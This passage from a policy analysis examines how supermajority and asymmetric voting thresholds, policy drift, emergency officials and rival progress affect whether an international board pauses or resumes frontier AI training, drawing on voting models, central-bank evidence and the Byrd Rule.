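The students' behaviour was broadly consistent with this. The veto player's share rose gradually over the rounds, and more slowly when the game was more likely to continue. When a veto player's proposal passed in the shorter games, it raised the proposer's share by 12.8 tokens on average and the better-treated partner's by 5.8. In the longer games the figures were 7.7 and 9.0. Members therefore seem to have demanded more in return for accepting a worse default when it would matter for longer.

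Once the veto player had at least 40 of the 60 tokens, it still had at least 40 in the next round 98% of the time in the longer games and 97% in the shorter ones. This is relevant to proposals to give powerful states a veto. If a joint project repeatedly divided its computing time among members, and each division stayed in force until they approved a new one, a state with a veto could block any cut to its share and gradually increase it.

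When a division gave each member at least 15 tokens, the next one did too 80% of the time in the longer games and 55% in the shorter ones. The theory wrongly predicted that a committee would immediately abandon a division that gave all three members a substantial share. The students may have cared about fairness, or may have kept to an equal division because each expected the others to do so. Either motive could also explain part of the difference between long and short games, which makes the evidence that members strategically protected the default less clear.

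The experiment also differs from a vote on AI training because the members were dividing a fixed sum and their preferences never changed. One member's gain was always another's loss, so the three never all wanted the same change. The experiment therefore could not show whether people vote against something that everyone currently wants.

### Interest-rate committees

Central banks fit the model more closely. The committee meets regularly, economic conditions change between meetings, and the interest rate stays where it is until the committee changes it. Members also often agree on which direction the rate should move.

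The Bank of Israel allows a comparison between decisions made by one person and by a group. Until 2010 its governor set the interest rate alone. A new law then gave the decision to a committee of six, which votes by simple majority, and the governor breaks ties. Ruge-Murcia and Riboni (2016), in *Collective versus Individual Decisionmaking*, examined 257 decisions from 1995 to 2015. The rate stayed the same in 40% of decisions by single governors and 72% of decisions under the new law.

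Stanley Fischer was governor before and after the change, which helps to rule out personality as the explanation. The rate stayed the same in 44% of his decisions as sole decision-maker and in 62% of decisions after the law took effect. The difference is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.044), and the global financial crisis fell in the earlier period. Ruge-Murcia and Riboni also estimated that a single governor facing the same inflation and unemployment as the committee would have changed the rate more often and by larger amounts.

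The comparison has some weaknesses. The committee did not formally take over until October 2011, so the governor still made the first 16 decisions in the later period, though minutes from the time suggest that Fischer was already consulting more widely. From April 2015 the rate was also stuck at 0.1%, close to its practical minimum. Leaving out the nine decisions from then on lowers the later figure from 72% to about 67%, still far above 40%.

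Greater inertia on a committee does not by itself show a voting bias. Under simple majority rule, Dziuda and Loeper's model predicts that the bias has no effect on the outcome. A possible explanation for inertia at central banks is that members seek broader agreement than their rules require. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia's *Monetary Policy by Committee* (2010) compared four models of voting with actual decisions at the Bank of Canada, the Bank of England, the European Central Bank, Sweden's Riksbank and the US Federal Reserve. The consensus model, in which a change needs a supermajority, fitted best at all five.

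The chair may also produce this pattern without any unwritten threshold. *How do central banks make decisions?*, a 2022 study of the Bank of Canada, found the same outcome in a model where the chair and the median member share the power to make proposals and the chair is moderately accommodating.

If committees do behave as though they need a supermajority, simple majority rule may be a weaker remedy than the theory suggests. An AI board that could pause a run with five votes might still wait until seven or eight governments supported a pause. The pivotal members would then be governments further from the centre, which would have a reason to protect the default.

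The consensus model also explains the unchanged rates without voting bias. A supermajority rule keeps a range of defaults in place even when members vote for what they currently want, as it did with the nine-member board's budget. Ruge-Murcia and Riboni assume that members ignore how today's rate will affect the next meeting, so their estimates cannot distinguish members who disagree from members who agree but are protecting a future default.

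The evidence from laboratory committees and central banks does not include a comparison of a carried-over default with a fixed one under the same voting rule. Researchers would need committees whose members' preferences change from round to round and sometimes coincide. If members voted against changes that would benefit them in the current round more often when the default carried over than when it was fixed, the voting bias would be the likely reason.

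## Why making pauses easy to vote for can make them rare

Suppose the nine-member board adopts an asymmetric threshold, so that five members can pause training but six must agree to restart it. In a single vote, the rule can only make a pause more likely. Over many votes, it can make a pause less likely, because members who doubt that they could restart training may refuse to pause it.

Dziuda and Loeper illustrate this in their 2011 working paper with a committee of three. Two members can move policy to the option the rule favours, but all three must agree to move it back. Below, the favoured option is a pause.

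### A committee of three

As before, *θ* is a member's current preference for training. Each member's *θ* has its own average, and the same common shock as in the two-government example moves everyone's *θ* at each meeting. Member 1 leans towards pausing, with an average of −0.3. Member 2 leans towards training, with an average of 0.5, and member 3 leans further towards training. The weight on the next meeting's payoffs, *δ*, is 0.9.

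Because the shock moves everyone equally, member 1 wants a pause whenever member 2 does, and members 2 and 3 want training whenever member 1 does. Member 2 therefore decides whether a run stops, member 1 decides whether it restarts, and member 3 never affects the result.

Under simple majority rule, member 2 decides both questions and wants training whenever the shock is above −0.5, which happens at 69% of meetings. Under the asymmetric rule, if members vote for what they currently want, a run stops with probability 0.31 at each meeting and a pause ends with probability 0.38. In the long run, training goes ahead at 0.38/(0.38 + 0.31), or 55%, of meetings, so pauses are more common than under majority rule, as intended.

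| Votes to pause | Votes to resume | How members vote | Long-run share of meetings with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | For what they currently want, or looking ahead | 0.69 |
| 2 | 3 | For what they currently want | 0.55 |
| 2 | 3 | Looking ahead | 0.9996 |

When members consider how today's vote will affect later ones, pauses almost disappear. The working paper assigns the value 0.3 to member 3, which must be a misprint because it contradicts the paper's ranking of the members. The calculation reproduces all three figures when member 1 has the 0.3 instead.

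### Why member 2 refuses to pause

Solving the paper's equation gives voting cutoffs of about 2.7 for member 1 and −4.4 for member 2. Member 2 wants a pause at 31% of meetings but votes for one only when *θ* is below −4.4, which almost never happens.

The two-government formula, *−m × δP/(1 − δP)*, explains the size of these numbers. With these cutoffs, *P*, the share of meetings at which members 1 and 2 split, is 99.87%, so *δP/(1 − δP)* is about 8.9. This means today's default will last for the equivalent of about nine more meetings. Member 2's average preference for training at those meetings, *m*, is about 0.5, and 8.9 × 0.5 is about 4.4. Member 2 therefore has to want a pause almost nine times as strongly as it usually wants training before it will vote for one.

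Member 1 makes the same calculation during a pause. It wants training to resume at 38% of meetings, but it knows that member 2 will hardly ever agree to another pause. Its average preference for a pause when the two split is about 0.3, and 8.9 × 0.3 is about 2.7, so it blocks a restart unless its own *θ* exceeds 2.7.

Neither member starts with such an extreme position. If only one more meeting followed, their cutoffs would be −0.11 and 0.11. But the same feedback that arises between the two governments then widens the gap until they almost never agree.

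The asymmetric rule harms even the member it was meant to help, because member 1's veto over restarting is worth less than the pauses it loses. Under simple majority rule, member 1's average payoff is 0.59 per meeting, because member 2 agrees to pause whenever it wants to. Under the asymmetric rule, member 1 averages about −0.30 if the committee inherits a run and about 0.30 if it inherits a pause.

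### Where the committee starts

The 0.9996 figure is an average over an extremely long time. At each meeting under the asymmetric rule, a run has about a five in ten million chance of stopping, and a pause has about a 13 in ten thousand chance of ending. If the committee met monthly, an average pause would last about 63 years and an average period of training more than 100,000 years.

Whatever is happening when the committee first meets will probably continue. A committee that inherits a training run will almost certainly never stop it. If the committee starts during a pause, there is an 85% chance that training will still be paused ten years later, even though two of its three members usually want to train.

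The same rule could therefore have opposite effects on two joint AI projects. A board that took over a company's training run would keep training, while the board of a new laboratory might never approve its first run. Founders who chose an asymmetric threshold to make pauses easier would achieve that aim only where no run had started.

### The votes needed to restart

The result does not mean that a low threshold for pausing is itself a mistake. The damage comes from the high threshold for restarting.

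The example also applies to the nine-member board. Suppose members 1 to 4 each have an average of −0.3 and members 5 to 9 each have an average of 0.5. If a pause needs five votes, at least one must come from the group that leans towards training. If a restart needs six votes, at least one must come from the group that leans towards pausing. The pivotal members have the same preferences as members 2 and 1 of the committee of three, so the numbers are the same.

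| Votes to pause, out of nine | Votes to resume | Training if members vote for what they currently want | Training if they look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.55 | 0.9996 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.55 | 0.9996 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

On this board, lowering the pause threshold from six votes to five changes nothing, because the fifth and sixth votes both come from governments that lean towards training. Lowering it to four solves the problem, because member 4 can then stop a run with the support of members 1 to 3 and restart it with the support of members 5 to 9. Since member 4 always gets its way, it has no reason to protect a default.

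In general, if pausing takes *p* votes and resuming takes *r* votes on a board of *n* members, member *p* decides on pauses and member *n − r + 1* decides on restarts. When *p + r = n + 1*, these are the same member and the voting bias disappears, as it does under simple majority. Dziuda and Loeper's formal conditions exclude rules that let a minority change policy, but the reasoning is the same.

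If four votes can pause training and six are needed to restart it, the rule works like one requiring six votes at every meeting to continue training. Four governments can then keep training halted against the wishes of the other five. Founders who find that unacceptable could lower the threshold for restarting to five.

The problem can also arise when different people hold the powers to halt and restart training. Under some proposals, one manager can halt a run but a board supermajority must approve the restart. A manager who usually favours training would then be in member 2's position and might hesitate to order a short precautionary halt.

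### When the rule works as intended

The reversal depends on how much members care about the future. Dziuda and Loeper's 2010 draft finds cutoffs by working backwards from a final meeting. With *δ* at 0.88 instead of 0.9, that method gives a training share of 0.58, below the 0.69 under simple majority, so the asymmetric rule then reduces training, as its designers wanted. Once *δ* passes a threshold between 0.88 and 0.89, the mild solution disappears and pauses become very rare.

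Impatience is unlikely to solve this problem for a real board, however. With monthly meetings, a *δ* of 0.9 means that a payoff a year away is worth only 28% of the same payoff today, and most governments probably care more about next year than that. Even at a *δ* of 0.88, the model also has a solution in which members expect constant deadlock and training goes ahead at 99% of meetings.

A short-lived board is more likely to pause. At its last meeting, member 2 votes to pause whenever it wants to, which is 31% of the time. It votes to pause 19% of the time with ten meetings left, about 14% with thirty, and practically never with a hundred. A board that supervised one run and then dissolved could use an asymmetric threshold without much risk, but a permanent board could not.

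The result also depends on the pivotal members' preferences. If member 2's average is 0.4 rather than 0.5, training goes ahead at 53% of meetings under the asymmetric rule, compared with 66% under simple majority. The two members' preferences are then slightly closer, and the feedback between their votes stops before it dominates their decisions.

The rule also works if member 2 leans towards pausing. Suppose member 2's average is −0.5 and member 1's is −1.3, the same distance apart as in the original example. Training then goes ahead at 10% of meetings, compared with 31% under simple majority. Complete deadlock cannot develop, because if the two always split, member 2 would usually prefer the pause and have no reason to defend training. The rule therefore backfires only where the member who decides on pauses usually wants to train, which is also where its designers would most want extra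 pauses.

A severe enough accident would still stop the run, since every cutoff in the example is finite. The normal distribution makes shocks of the required size almost impossible, but real accidents may not follow that distribution. The bias is also weaker for lasting dangers, as it was for the two governments. Suppose a rare danger has a 90% chance of persisting to the next meeting, while other situations last only one meeting. In the 2010 draft's extension to lasting shocks, the cutoff for that danger would be about a tenth of its usual size, so Member 2 would vote to pause once *θ* fell below about −0.44.

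### Promises to restart

Members would also agree to more pauses if they trusted each other to end them. Chicago Policy Review's *How Fear of the Future Causes Political Gridlock* (2017) suggests that legislators who could credibly commit to short-term measures might respond better to economic shocks. On the AI board, member 1 would promise to approve a restart whenever it no longer wanted a pause, and member 2 would promise to approve a pause whenever it wanted one.

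Both members would gain if everyone voted for what they currently wanted. Compared with training that never stopped, member 2 would average 0.78 per meeting instead of 0.50, and member 1 would average 0.70 instead of −0.30. Member 1 would still be tempted to break its promise during a pause, since it could gain up to 0.3 by keeping the pause as the default. But if member 2 responded by refusing all later pauses, the two would be back in deadlock, and member 1 would average about 0.30 instead of 0.70, a discounted loss of more than 3. On these numbers, the threat of deadlock is enough to make the promise credible.

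Dziuda and Loeper rule out such arrangements by assuming that members ignore how others voted in the past. They defend this assumption for legislatures, where members come and go and may lack the institutional memory to reward or punish old votes. In a related model of committee votes with incomplete information, Anesi (2018) found an equilibrium in which members do almost as well as if they could commit in advance to applying the decision rule honestly.

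Governments on an AI board would have diplomats and records, so they might remember a broken promise better than individual legislators do. But a new government may not feel bound by its predecessor's promise, and the threat works only if the board expects to keep meeting. Members could also disagree about whether the conditions for a restart had been met. If a pause ended automatically, members would not have to trust each other's future votes.

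### The Byrd Rule

Dziuda and Loeper take their real case from the United States Senate. Most bills there need 60 of 100 votes, because opponents can otherwise filibuster, prolonging debate indefinitely. In 1974 Congress created an exception called reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending bills by simple majority. The Byrd Rule, adopted in 1985, lets senators object to "extraneous" provisions in these bills, and overriding an objection takes 60 votes. One test for an extraneous provision, listed in Legislative Procedure's *What the Byrd Rule Actually Does*, is whether it increases the deficit beyond the years the budget covers.

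Cutting the long-term deficit is therefore easier than increasing it, just as pausing training is easier than resuming it under the asymmetric rule. Dziuda and Loeper suggested that Democrats might refuse to cut the deficit in good times because it would be hard to raise again. The deficit might then be harder to reduce than if the filibuster applied to every budget measure or to none.

They offered this as a conjecture and did not test it with Senate votes. It also leaves out that the Byrd Rule restricts increases in the deficit only after the budget period, which is often ten years. Senators who agreed to cut the deficit in good times could still pass temporary spending in a recession by simple majority, so they would have less to fear than member 2 does.

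Senators have also found ways around the rule. In 2017 Congress made many tax cuts expire at the end of 2025 to comply with it. VerBruggen (2025) explains in *A Better Byrd Rule* that Republicans made those cuts permanent through reconciliation in 2025 by measuring the cost against "current policy", which already included them. He notes that this broke with standard practice but not with any written rule. Senators who expect future majorities to do the same have little reason to see a deficit cut as hard to reverse.

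The original aim has also become less clear. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2021) describes deficit reduction as the main focus of reconciliation, although in some years Congress has used it to cut taxes and increase some spending. Gould (2024) argues that the Senate now applies the Byrd Rule in ways so far from deficit reduction that nobody agrees on the rule's purpose. According to R Street Institute's *Reconciliation Reveals Cracks in the Budget Process*, the rule makes it hard to address major sources of debt such as Social Security. The rule limits which subjects a reconciliation bill can cover, so large deficits since 1985 are not evidence that senators voted strategically.

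American states provide a somewhat closer test, because some require a supermajority to raise taxes but not to cut them. PoliSciData's *How Do US States Navigate Supermajority Tax Rules Over Time?* reports that these requirements restrained tax increases at first but lost influence about a decade after states adopted them. To test for voting bias, researchers would also need to know whether legislators became less willing to cut taxes that they would later struggle to raise.

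*Voting Rules in a Changing Environment* (Loeper and Dziuda, 2014) concluded that favouring a policy in the voting rule can make the outcome less favourable to it. The published version, *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2018), has a more cautious abstract. It says that members' strategic voting works against whatever bias the rule contains, and that earlier research therefore overestimated the effect of fiscally conservative budget procedures. An asymmetric threshold may thus work in the intended direction, but less strongly than its designers expect. The complete reversal in the committee of three depends on particular numbers, while the tendency of strategic voting to counteract the rule's bias is more general.

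Other economists still recommend supermajorities for risky fiscal decisions. *Optimal Supermajority Threshold for Suspending Fiscal Rules* (Arawatari and Ono, 2026) models a governing party that borrows to pay for its own priorities because it may soon lose power, and finds that suspending a spending limit should require more than a simple majority. *Mechanisms for the Control of Fiscal Deficits* also finds that, under certain conditions, requiring a supermajority to approve a deficit can do better than either a strict rule or no rule. An AI board might face a similar problem if a government wants to finish a training run before an election.

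These arguments support a high threshold for the riskier choice, which seems to conflict with the committee of three. But a party that suspends a spending limit does not abolish it, so the limit remains the default for later budgets. Legislators can vote on each suspension without worrying about being unable to restore the limit. The equivalent on an AI board would be to require six votes for each limited period of training, with a halt as the default every time.

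## When the default changes without any vote

The committee of three chose between the same two options at every meeting. Events changed how much its members liked each option, but training meant the same thing in the tenth year as in the first. In a real run, the model gains abilities between meetings. A government that votes in March to let a run continue may find by June that its decision now covers a model it would never have approved.

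A default whose consequences change without a vote is a moving status quo. A status quo is endogenous if the policy itself changes only when members vote to change it. A minimum wage fixed in dollars is usually both, because it stays at the last figure legislators agreed on while inflation reduces what it buys each year.

Even a default that founders write into a treaty can move. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given ability about threefold a year, after two years a run at that limit would produce a model as capable as one that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on computation does not pause AI development, because algorithms and training data keep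 improving.

The treaty's Executive Council would have to lower the limit by two-thirds every year to keep the ban as strict as it was on the first day, and either the United States or China could block each reduction. The treaty's approved list of training methods would slow this loosening.

### Policy drift

Political scientists call this process policy drift. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, Hacker (2004) used "drift" for changes in a policy's operation or effect that occur without significant changes in its structure. Most scholars had concluded that the American welfare state survived the attacks on it after the 1970s, because Congress rarely made deep cuts to its programmes. Hacker agreed that deep cuts were rare but argued that the programmes covered a shrinking share of the risks families faced, because they had not changed as society did.

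Drift helps whoever likes the direction things are already moving. In the early 1990s, campaigners wanted the government to extend health coverage because private insurance was reaching fewer people. Conservatives and affected businesses defeated the reform. A list of enacted laws would show no change, yet protection kept declining, which suited those who wanted a smaller role for the state. On an AI board with a stop rule, the members who want the most training are in the same position as the opponents of health reform, because they only have to keep the others from reaching the threshold.

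Hacker accepted that some drift is accidental. He and the political scientist Paul Pierson later confined drift to cases where policymakers know of alternatives but fail to act, because intense minorities pressure them or somebody uses a veto. The two cases need different remedies. A board that has not noticed what a model can now do needs better tests, but if four members are blocking a halt that the other five want, better tests will help only if they change somebody's mind.

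### A run that gains one level a month

A simple example shows how far a run can drift before a board stops it. A nine-member board votes every month on whether to stop training a model, which starts at ability level 0 and gains one level a month. Member 1 wants training to stop at level 1, member 2 at level 2, and so on up to member 9. Each member votes to stop once the model has reached that member's preferred level.

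Under a six-vote stop rule, the motion to stop gets five votes at level 5 and fails. A month later member 6 joins, and training halts at level 6. A simple majority rule would have halted it at level 5. Under a six-vote renewal rule, training continues at level 3 with the votes of members 4 to 9. At level 4 only members 5 to 9 want to continue, so training halts there.

| Votes needed, out of nine | Level at which a stop rule halts training | Level at which a renewal rule halts training |
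|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

The two levels in each row mark the ends of the range of defaults that no motion can change. A computing budget inside that range stayed where it was. A run under a stop rule moves up through the range from the bottom, and members can't stop it until it reaches the top.

In this example, deadlock over a moving default is temporary. The board splits five to four at level 5 and agrees a month later, but only because the run has gone on long enough to satisfy a sixth member. By then, the members who wanted to stop earliest are further from what they wanted.

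Real progress is harder to divide into levels. Epoch AI's index of model capability has risen by about 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024. On the same index, the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) trail the best closed models by an average of eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, the frontier advances eight points in about seven months, during which a board that met quarterly would meet roughly two or three times.

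The index tracks released models, but ability may rise much less evenly within a single run. If the run in the example jumped from level 4 to level 8 between two votes, a six-vote stop rule would halt it at level 8, two levels higher than member 6 wanted. A renewal rule would already have halted it at level 4.

### What deliberation adds

Governments rarely vote on a motion on the day somebody proposes it, because their experts want to see the evidence and ministers have to agree a position at home. If a motion to stop training first has six supporters when the run is at level 6, and training continues during two months of deliberation, the run will be at level 8 when the motion takes effect. If training is suspended while members deliberate, the run stays at level 6.

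Members could allow for the delay by acting early. At level 4, members 1 to 6 could pass a motion to halt the run two months later, because all of them prefer level 6 to anything later. This works if members can predict the run's progress. It fails when a model gains abilities nobody expected, which is when the board would most want to act quickly.

Automatic suspension solves that problem but lets anyone who can propose a motion stop training. Member 1 could propose a halt at level 1, lose the vote, and propose another the next day. The founders would need to limit suspensions, such as by requiring three members to call for one, ending it after two weeks, and allowing only one each quarter. With chips that cost $300 million a month, a two-week suspension would leave at most about $150 million worth of computing idle.

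The rule also determines who gains from long discussions. If training continues during the talks, members 7 to 9 have a reason to ask for another expert report. If it stops, members 1 to 3 have that reason. A deadline for the vote would limit both groups' incentive to delay.

### Handing the adjustment to somebody else

A board that cannot keep up with a moving default could delegate the job of responding to it. Callander and Krehbiel analysed this remedy for the United States Congress and its agencies in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, a 2012 working paper published in 2014. Their two-period model applies fairly easily to a joint AI project.

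Let *p* be the amount of computation the board allows. The models' ability is then *p + ω*, where *ω* is everything the board does not control, such as the speed of algorithmic progress. In the first period *ω* is zero. In the second it is either *+γ* or *−γ*, with equal probability, and everyone can see which. Each member's loss in a period is the square of the distance between *p + ω* and the member's ideal. Changing *p* requires the votes of two pivotal members, a cautious one with ideal *l* and one keen on training with ideal *r*.

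Callander and Krehbiel consider drift that is too small to push the outcome outside the range between *l* and *r*. The two pivotal members then never agree to change *p*, but the outcome still moves. If the policy in force at the start is *s*, a member with ideal *x* expects a total loss over the two periods of

*2(s − x)² + γ²*.

The first term comes from ordinary disagreement about the best policy. The second is the cost of drift, which is the same for every member because they all dislike uncertainty. All would therefore gain from an agreement to offset the drift in the second period, but the agreement would not hold. If progress turned out faster than expected, the outcome would move towards the keen member's ideal, and that member would block the correction. The cautious member would do the same if progress were slow.

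The members can escape this deadlock by giving an agency full control over *p*. An agency with ideal *a* sets *p* to *a − ω*, so the outcome is *a* in both periods. In the working paper's example, *l* is 0, *r* is 2, *s* is 1.5 and *γ* is 0.5. Both pivotal members then prefer delegation if the agency's ideal is between 1.39 and 1.54, even though they could not agree on any change to the policy itself.

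Once members have delegated, they cannot overrule the agency, because whatever it does, one pivotal member will prefer its choice to the alternative. Callander and Krehbiel describe the agency as being in a "supermajority bunker". The rule that prevents members from keeping their promises to one another also prevents them from taking the power back.

This result only partly supports the idea of an emergency official, because such an official can usually stop training but not speed it up. The table adds an official whose ideal is 1.5 to the example. It shows each pivotal member's expected loss in the second period when the official can adjust computation in both directions and when the official can only cut it.

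| Arrangement | Cautious member's loss | Keen member's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Official can raise or cut computation | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Official can only cut computation | 1.625 | 0.625 |

Both members gain from the first kind of official. The second kind is best for the cautious member but leaves the keen member worse off than with no official, so the keen member would vote against it. Founders who want a board to accept an emergency stop may therefore have to offer something in return, such as extra chips for a run that has fallen behind schedule.

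The assumption that drift is equally likely in either direction fits AI poorly, because a training run almost always adds ability and only the pace of progress is uncertain. *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* studies a case closer to a training run, in which policies fit the world less well over time, and finds that the usual account of gridlock no longer holds.

Delay gives members another reason to delegate. On the board with nine preferred levels, a two-month debate meant that training halted at level 8. Members 1 to 6 would prefer an official who could stop the run at once, at level 6, so the board would create the post. But whoever drafted the official's instructions could push for an earlier halt, because member 6 is two levels away from 8 and would accept a halt as early as level 4. Romer and Rosenthal's formula gives the same result, 2 × 6 − 8 = 4, with the slow vote as the bad default.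 Callander and Krehbiel found something similar when legislators can limit an agency's choices: those who control the agenda use the threat of drift to win better terms for themselves, and some of the drift remains.

### The risks of an emergency official

The conventional case for delegation, as Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet summarise it, is that an agency such as a central bank can respond quickly, while a polarised legislature may deadlock even over desirable policies. They also see a major downside. For an AI board, the greatest risk is probably that the official it delegates to turns out to want something different from what members expected.

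In Callander and Krehbiel's model, the agency's ideal policy never changes and everyone knows it. A real official may grow close to the company, or give way to a government that wants the run finished. If members 1 to 5 expected a halt at level 5 and the official lets training continue, their five votes are too few to dismiss the official under a six-vote rule. The board should therefore keep its own power to stop a run. It would then be no worse off than with no official, unless members paid less attention because they thought somebody else was watching.

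An official could also stop training too often. Someone who would be blamed for an accident, but not for a lost month, has good reason to halt at every alarm. If restarting then needs six votes, a halt over a false alarm could last a long time, and members who foresaw this would refuse to create the post. A time limit on the official's orders, like the draft treaty's 30-day limit on emergency changes, would reassure them. With a moving default, however, once a halt lapses after 30 days, the run goes back to gaining a level every month, and the board still lacks the sixth vote to stop it.

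### When outsiders keep training

A pause keeps the abilities of the project's own model constant, but the project's position relative to others can still change. The worldwide Halt that Barnett and Scher describe would cover every frontier developer, so none would gain ground during it. If nine governments pause alone, their rivals continue, so both of the board's options change over time, and a pause that looked safe in its first month may look dangerous in its sixth.

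Suppose the project pauses with a lead of seven months over its closest rival, and the rival closes the gap by one month every month. Member 9 wants to resume training once the lead is nine months or less, member 8 once it is eight months or less, and so on down to member 1, who would wait until only one month remained. Members 7 to 9 therefore want to resume immediately. If resuming takes five votes, training restarts after two months, with a five-month lead. If it takes six, training restarts after three months, with a four-month lead. If it takes all nine, training restarts after six months, with a one-month lead. Under the six-vote rule, a two-month debate that began once six members wanted to resume would cut the lead at restart from four months to two.

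A high threshold therefore delays the restart just as it delayed the halt. Whether this is dangerous depends on how large the lead is and how quickly rivals could close it.

The obvious rivals to a US-led project are Chinese companies. The writer Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026) that the leading American laboratories are six to nine months ahead and that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. Epoch AI found that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

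The gap between leading open-weight and closed AI models may be narrowing. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reported an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which two recent Chinese open-weight models performed as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

The size of the lead also depends on the test. In July 2026 Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* reported that a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI had "all but erased" the American lead, after it beat leading American models at one kind of web programming. Five days later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17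 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. A board would have to decide which abilities to measure before it could say how much a pause had reduced its lead.

### How fast a lead would shrink

All of these estimates describe a race in which both sides are advancing. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* that the important question is what the gap would become if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, based on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

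Nobody knows how much of a rival's progress depends on continued American progress. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts said this was not the only explanation for the narrowing gap. If half of a rival's progress depended on American progress, an American pause would halve the rival's speed, and a seven-month lead would last 14 months.

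That estimate is probably too simple. A rival can keep copying public models after their developer stops training, so it might close part of the gap as fast as before. But copying would not take it past the best model it could access. To move ahead, it would need its own chips and research, and China's shortage of computing power would hold it back most there. A paused project might therefore lose most of its lead fairly quickly but not be overtaken for some time. It could protect more of the lead by keeping its strongest model private during the pause.

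Finke considers an agreement between China and the NATO countries that limits training. He expects that a non-member's realistic chance of developing more advanced AI would be a likely reason to withdraw. He recommends that members give four months' notice before leaving, because developers have built a frontier data centre in about that time and members should be free to train again before the non-member's facility is ready. Withdrawal needs no vote, so a government that cannot win a majority for resuming training can end the pause for itself by giving notice. The other members would then face a new rival.

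### A one-month pause while governments meet

*A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, William MacAskill's proposal for Forethought, is meant to pause both the project and its rivals while governments talk. An intelligence explosion here means an AI-driven speed-up in technology on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month when the explosion began. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when it had begun.

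During the month, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties on matters such as further AI development, new weapons and resources in space. Other countries could send delegates only if they verifiably paused their own frontier development and did not steal model weights. This condition gives rivals some reason to stop training, but the incentive may be weak, since MacAskill expects that the United States would probably still make the final decisions.

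Because the experts' declaration would trigger the pause, nobody would need to win a vote while AI was advancing. MacAskill recognises that the plan could still fail if progress took only days or weeks, because delegates might arrive too late. He thinks such speed very unlikely, and suggests that governments could agree beforehand to pause as soon as the panel made its decision. The panel could also be wrong. A reader of the proposal objected that it might declare an explosion because AI had passed some benchmark, when progress was not accelerating.

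At worst, the pause would shorten the United States' lead by one month, which is a seventh of Epoch AI's average gap and a quarter of the smallest. MacAskill accepts that a month might be too long if the lead were only a few months, and that the pause would give other countries more time to try to steal model weights. His best guess is that the leader would be more than a month ahead. He also argues that pausing could make theft or a military strike less likely, because rivals would have more to gain from attending.

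The proposal is much less definite about what happens when the month ends. MacAskill suggests that governments could extend the convention if they needed more time, but he does not specify who would decide or how many would have to agree. The American promise covers only one month, so if the delegates reached no agreement, American companies would presumably resume training. A delegation that wanted this outcome could prolong the talks until the month ran out, as members 7 to 9 could under a stop rule. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) concedes that it is unclear whether the enforcement and technical details would work.

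## Choices that can be undone and choices that cannot

MacAskill's one-month pause would be easy to undo, because the United States could start training again as soon as the month ended. A project that lost its model weights to thieves could never get them back. This suggests that when one option is much harder to undo than the other, it should require a supermajority, and the other should be the default. If members wrongly keep the reversible option, they can correct the mistake at a later meeting, but they cannot correct the opposite mistake.

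### What waiting is worth

Suppose a board is considering a plan that nobody could undo. The plan has a 0.7 chance of being safe, which would be worth +10, and a 0.3 chance of being harmful, which would be worth −20. Its expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so going ahead looks slightly better than doing nothing. Now suppose that a year of tests would show whether the plan is safe, and that the delay would reduce the benefit by 10%. A board that waits goes ahead only if the plan is safe, so the expected value of waiting is 0.7 × 10 × 0.9 = 6.3. That is 5.3 more than going ahead now, even though the plan was already worth doing.

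Economists call this gain quasi-option value. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, Arrow and Fisher developed the idea in 1974, as did Henry. The chapter's example is a forest that a government could clear for farming. The government knows roughly what the crops would be worth but not what the forest contains. If it waits, it can still clear the forest later, but it can't restore the forest once it's cleared.

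Waiting is only valuable if the choice is hard to undo and members will learn something in the meantime. If the board could reverse a harmful plan at a loss of 2 instead of 20, going ahead at once would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4, slightly more than the 6.3 from waiting for tests that settle the question. With a loss of 20, even fairly weak tests can justify waiting. Suppose they have a probability *s* of settling the question, and that the board goes ahead a year late if they don't. Going ahead late without an answer is worth 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 20 = 0.3, so waiting is worth 6.3*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*). This is more than the 1 from going ahead at once if *s* is above about 12%.

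Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone goes ahead. Hanemann calls this "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985). Sometimes people can learn only by trying, and a small trial may then be better than waiting or committing fully. Suppose the plan has a 0.7 chance of being safe. If a trial loses 2 when the plan is harmful and gains 9, a year late, when it is safe, its expected value is 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 2 = 5.7.

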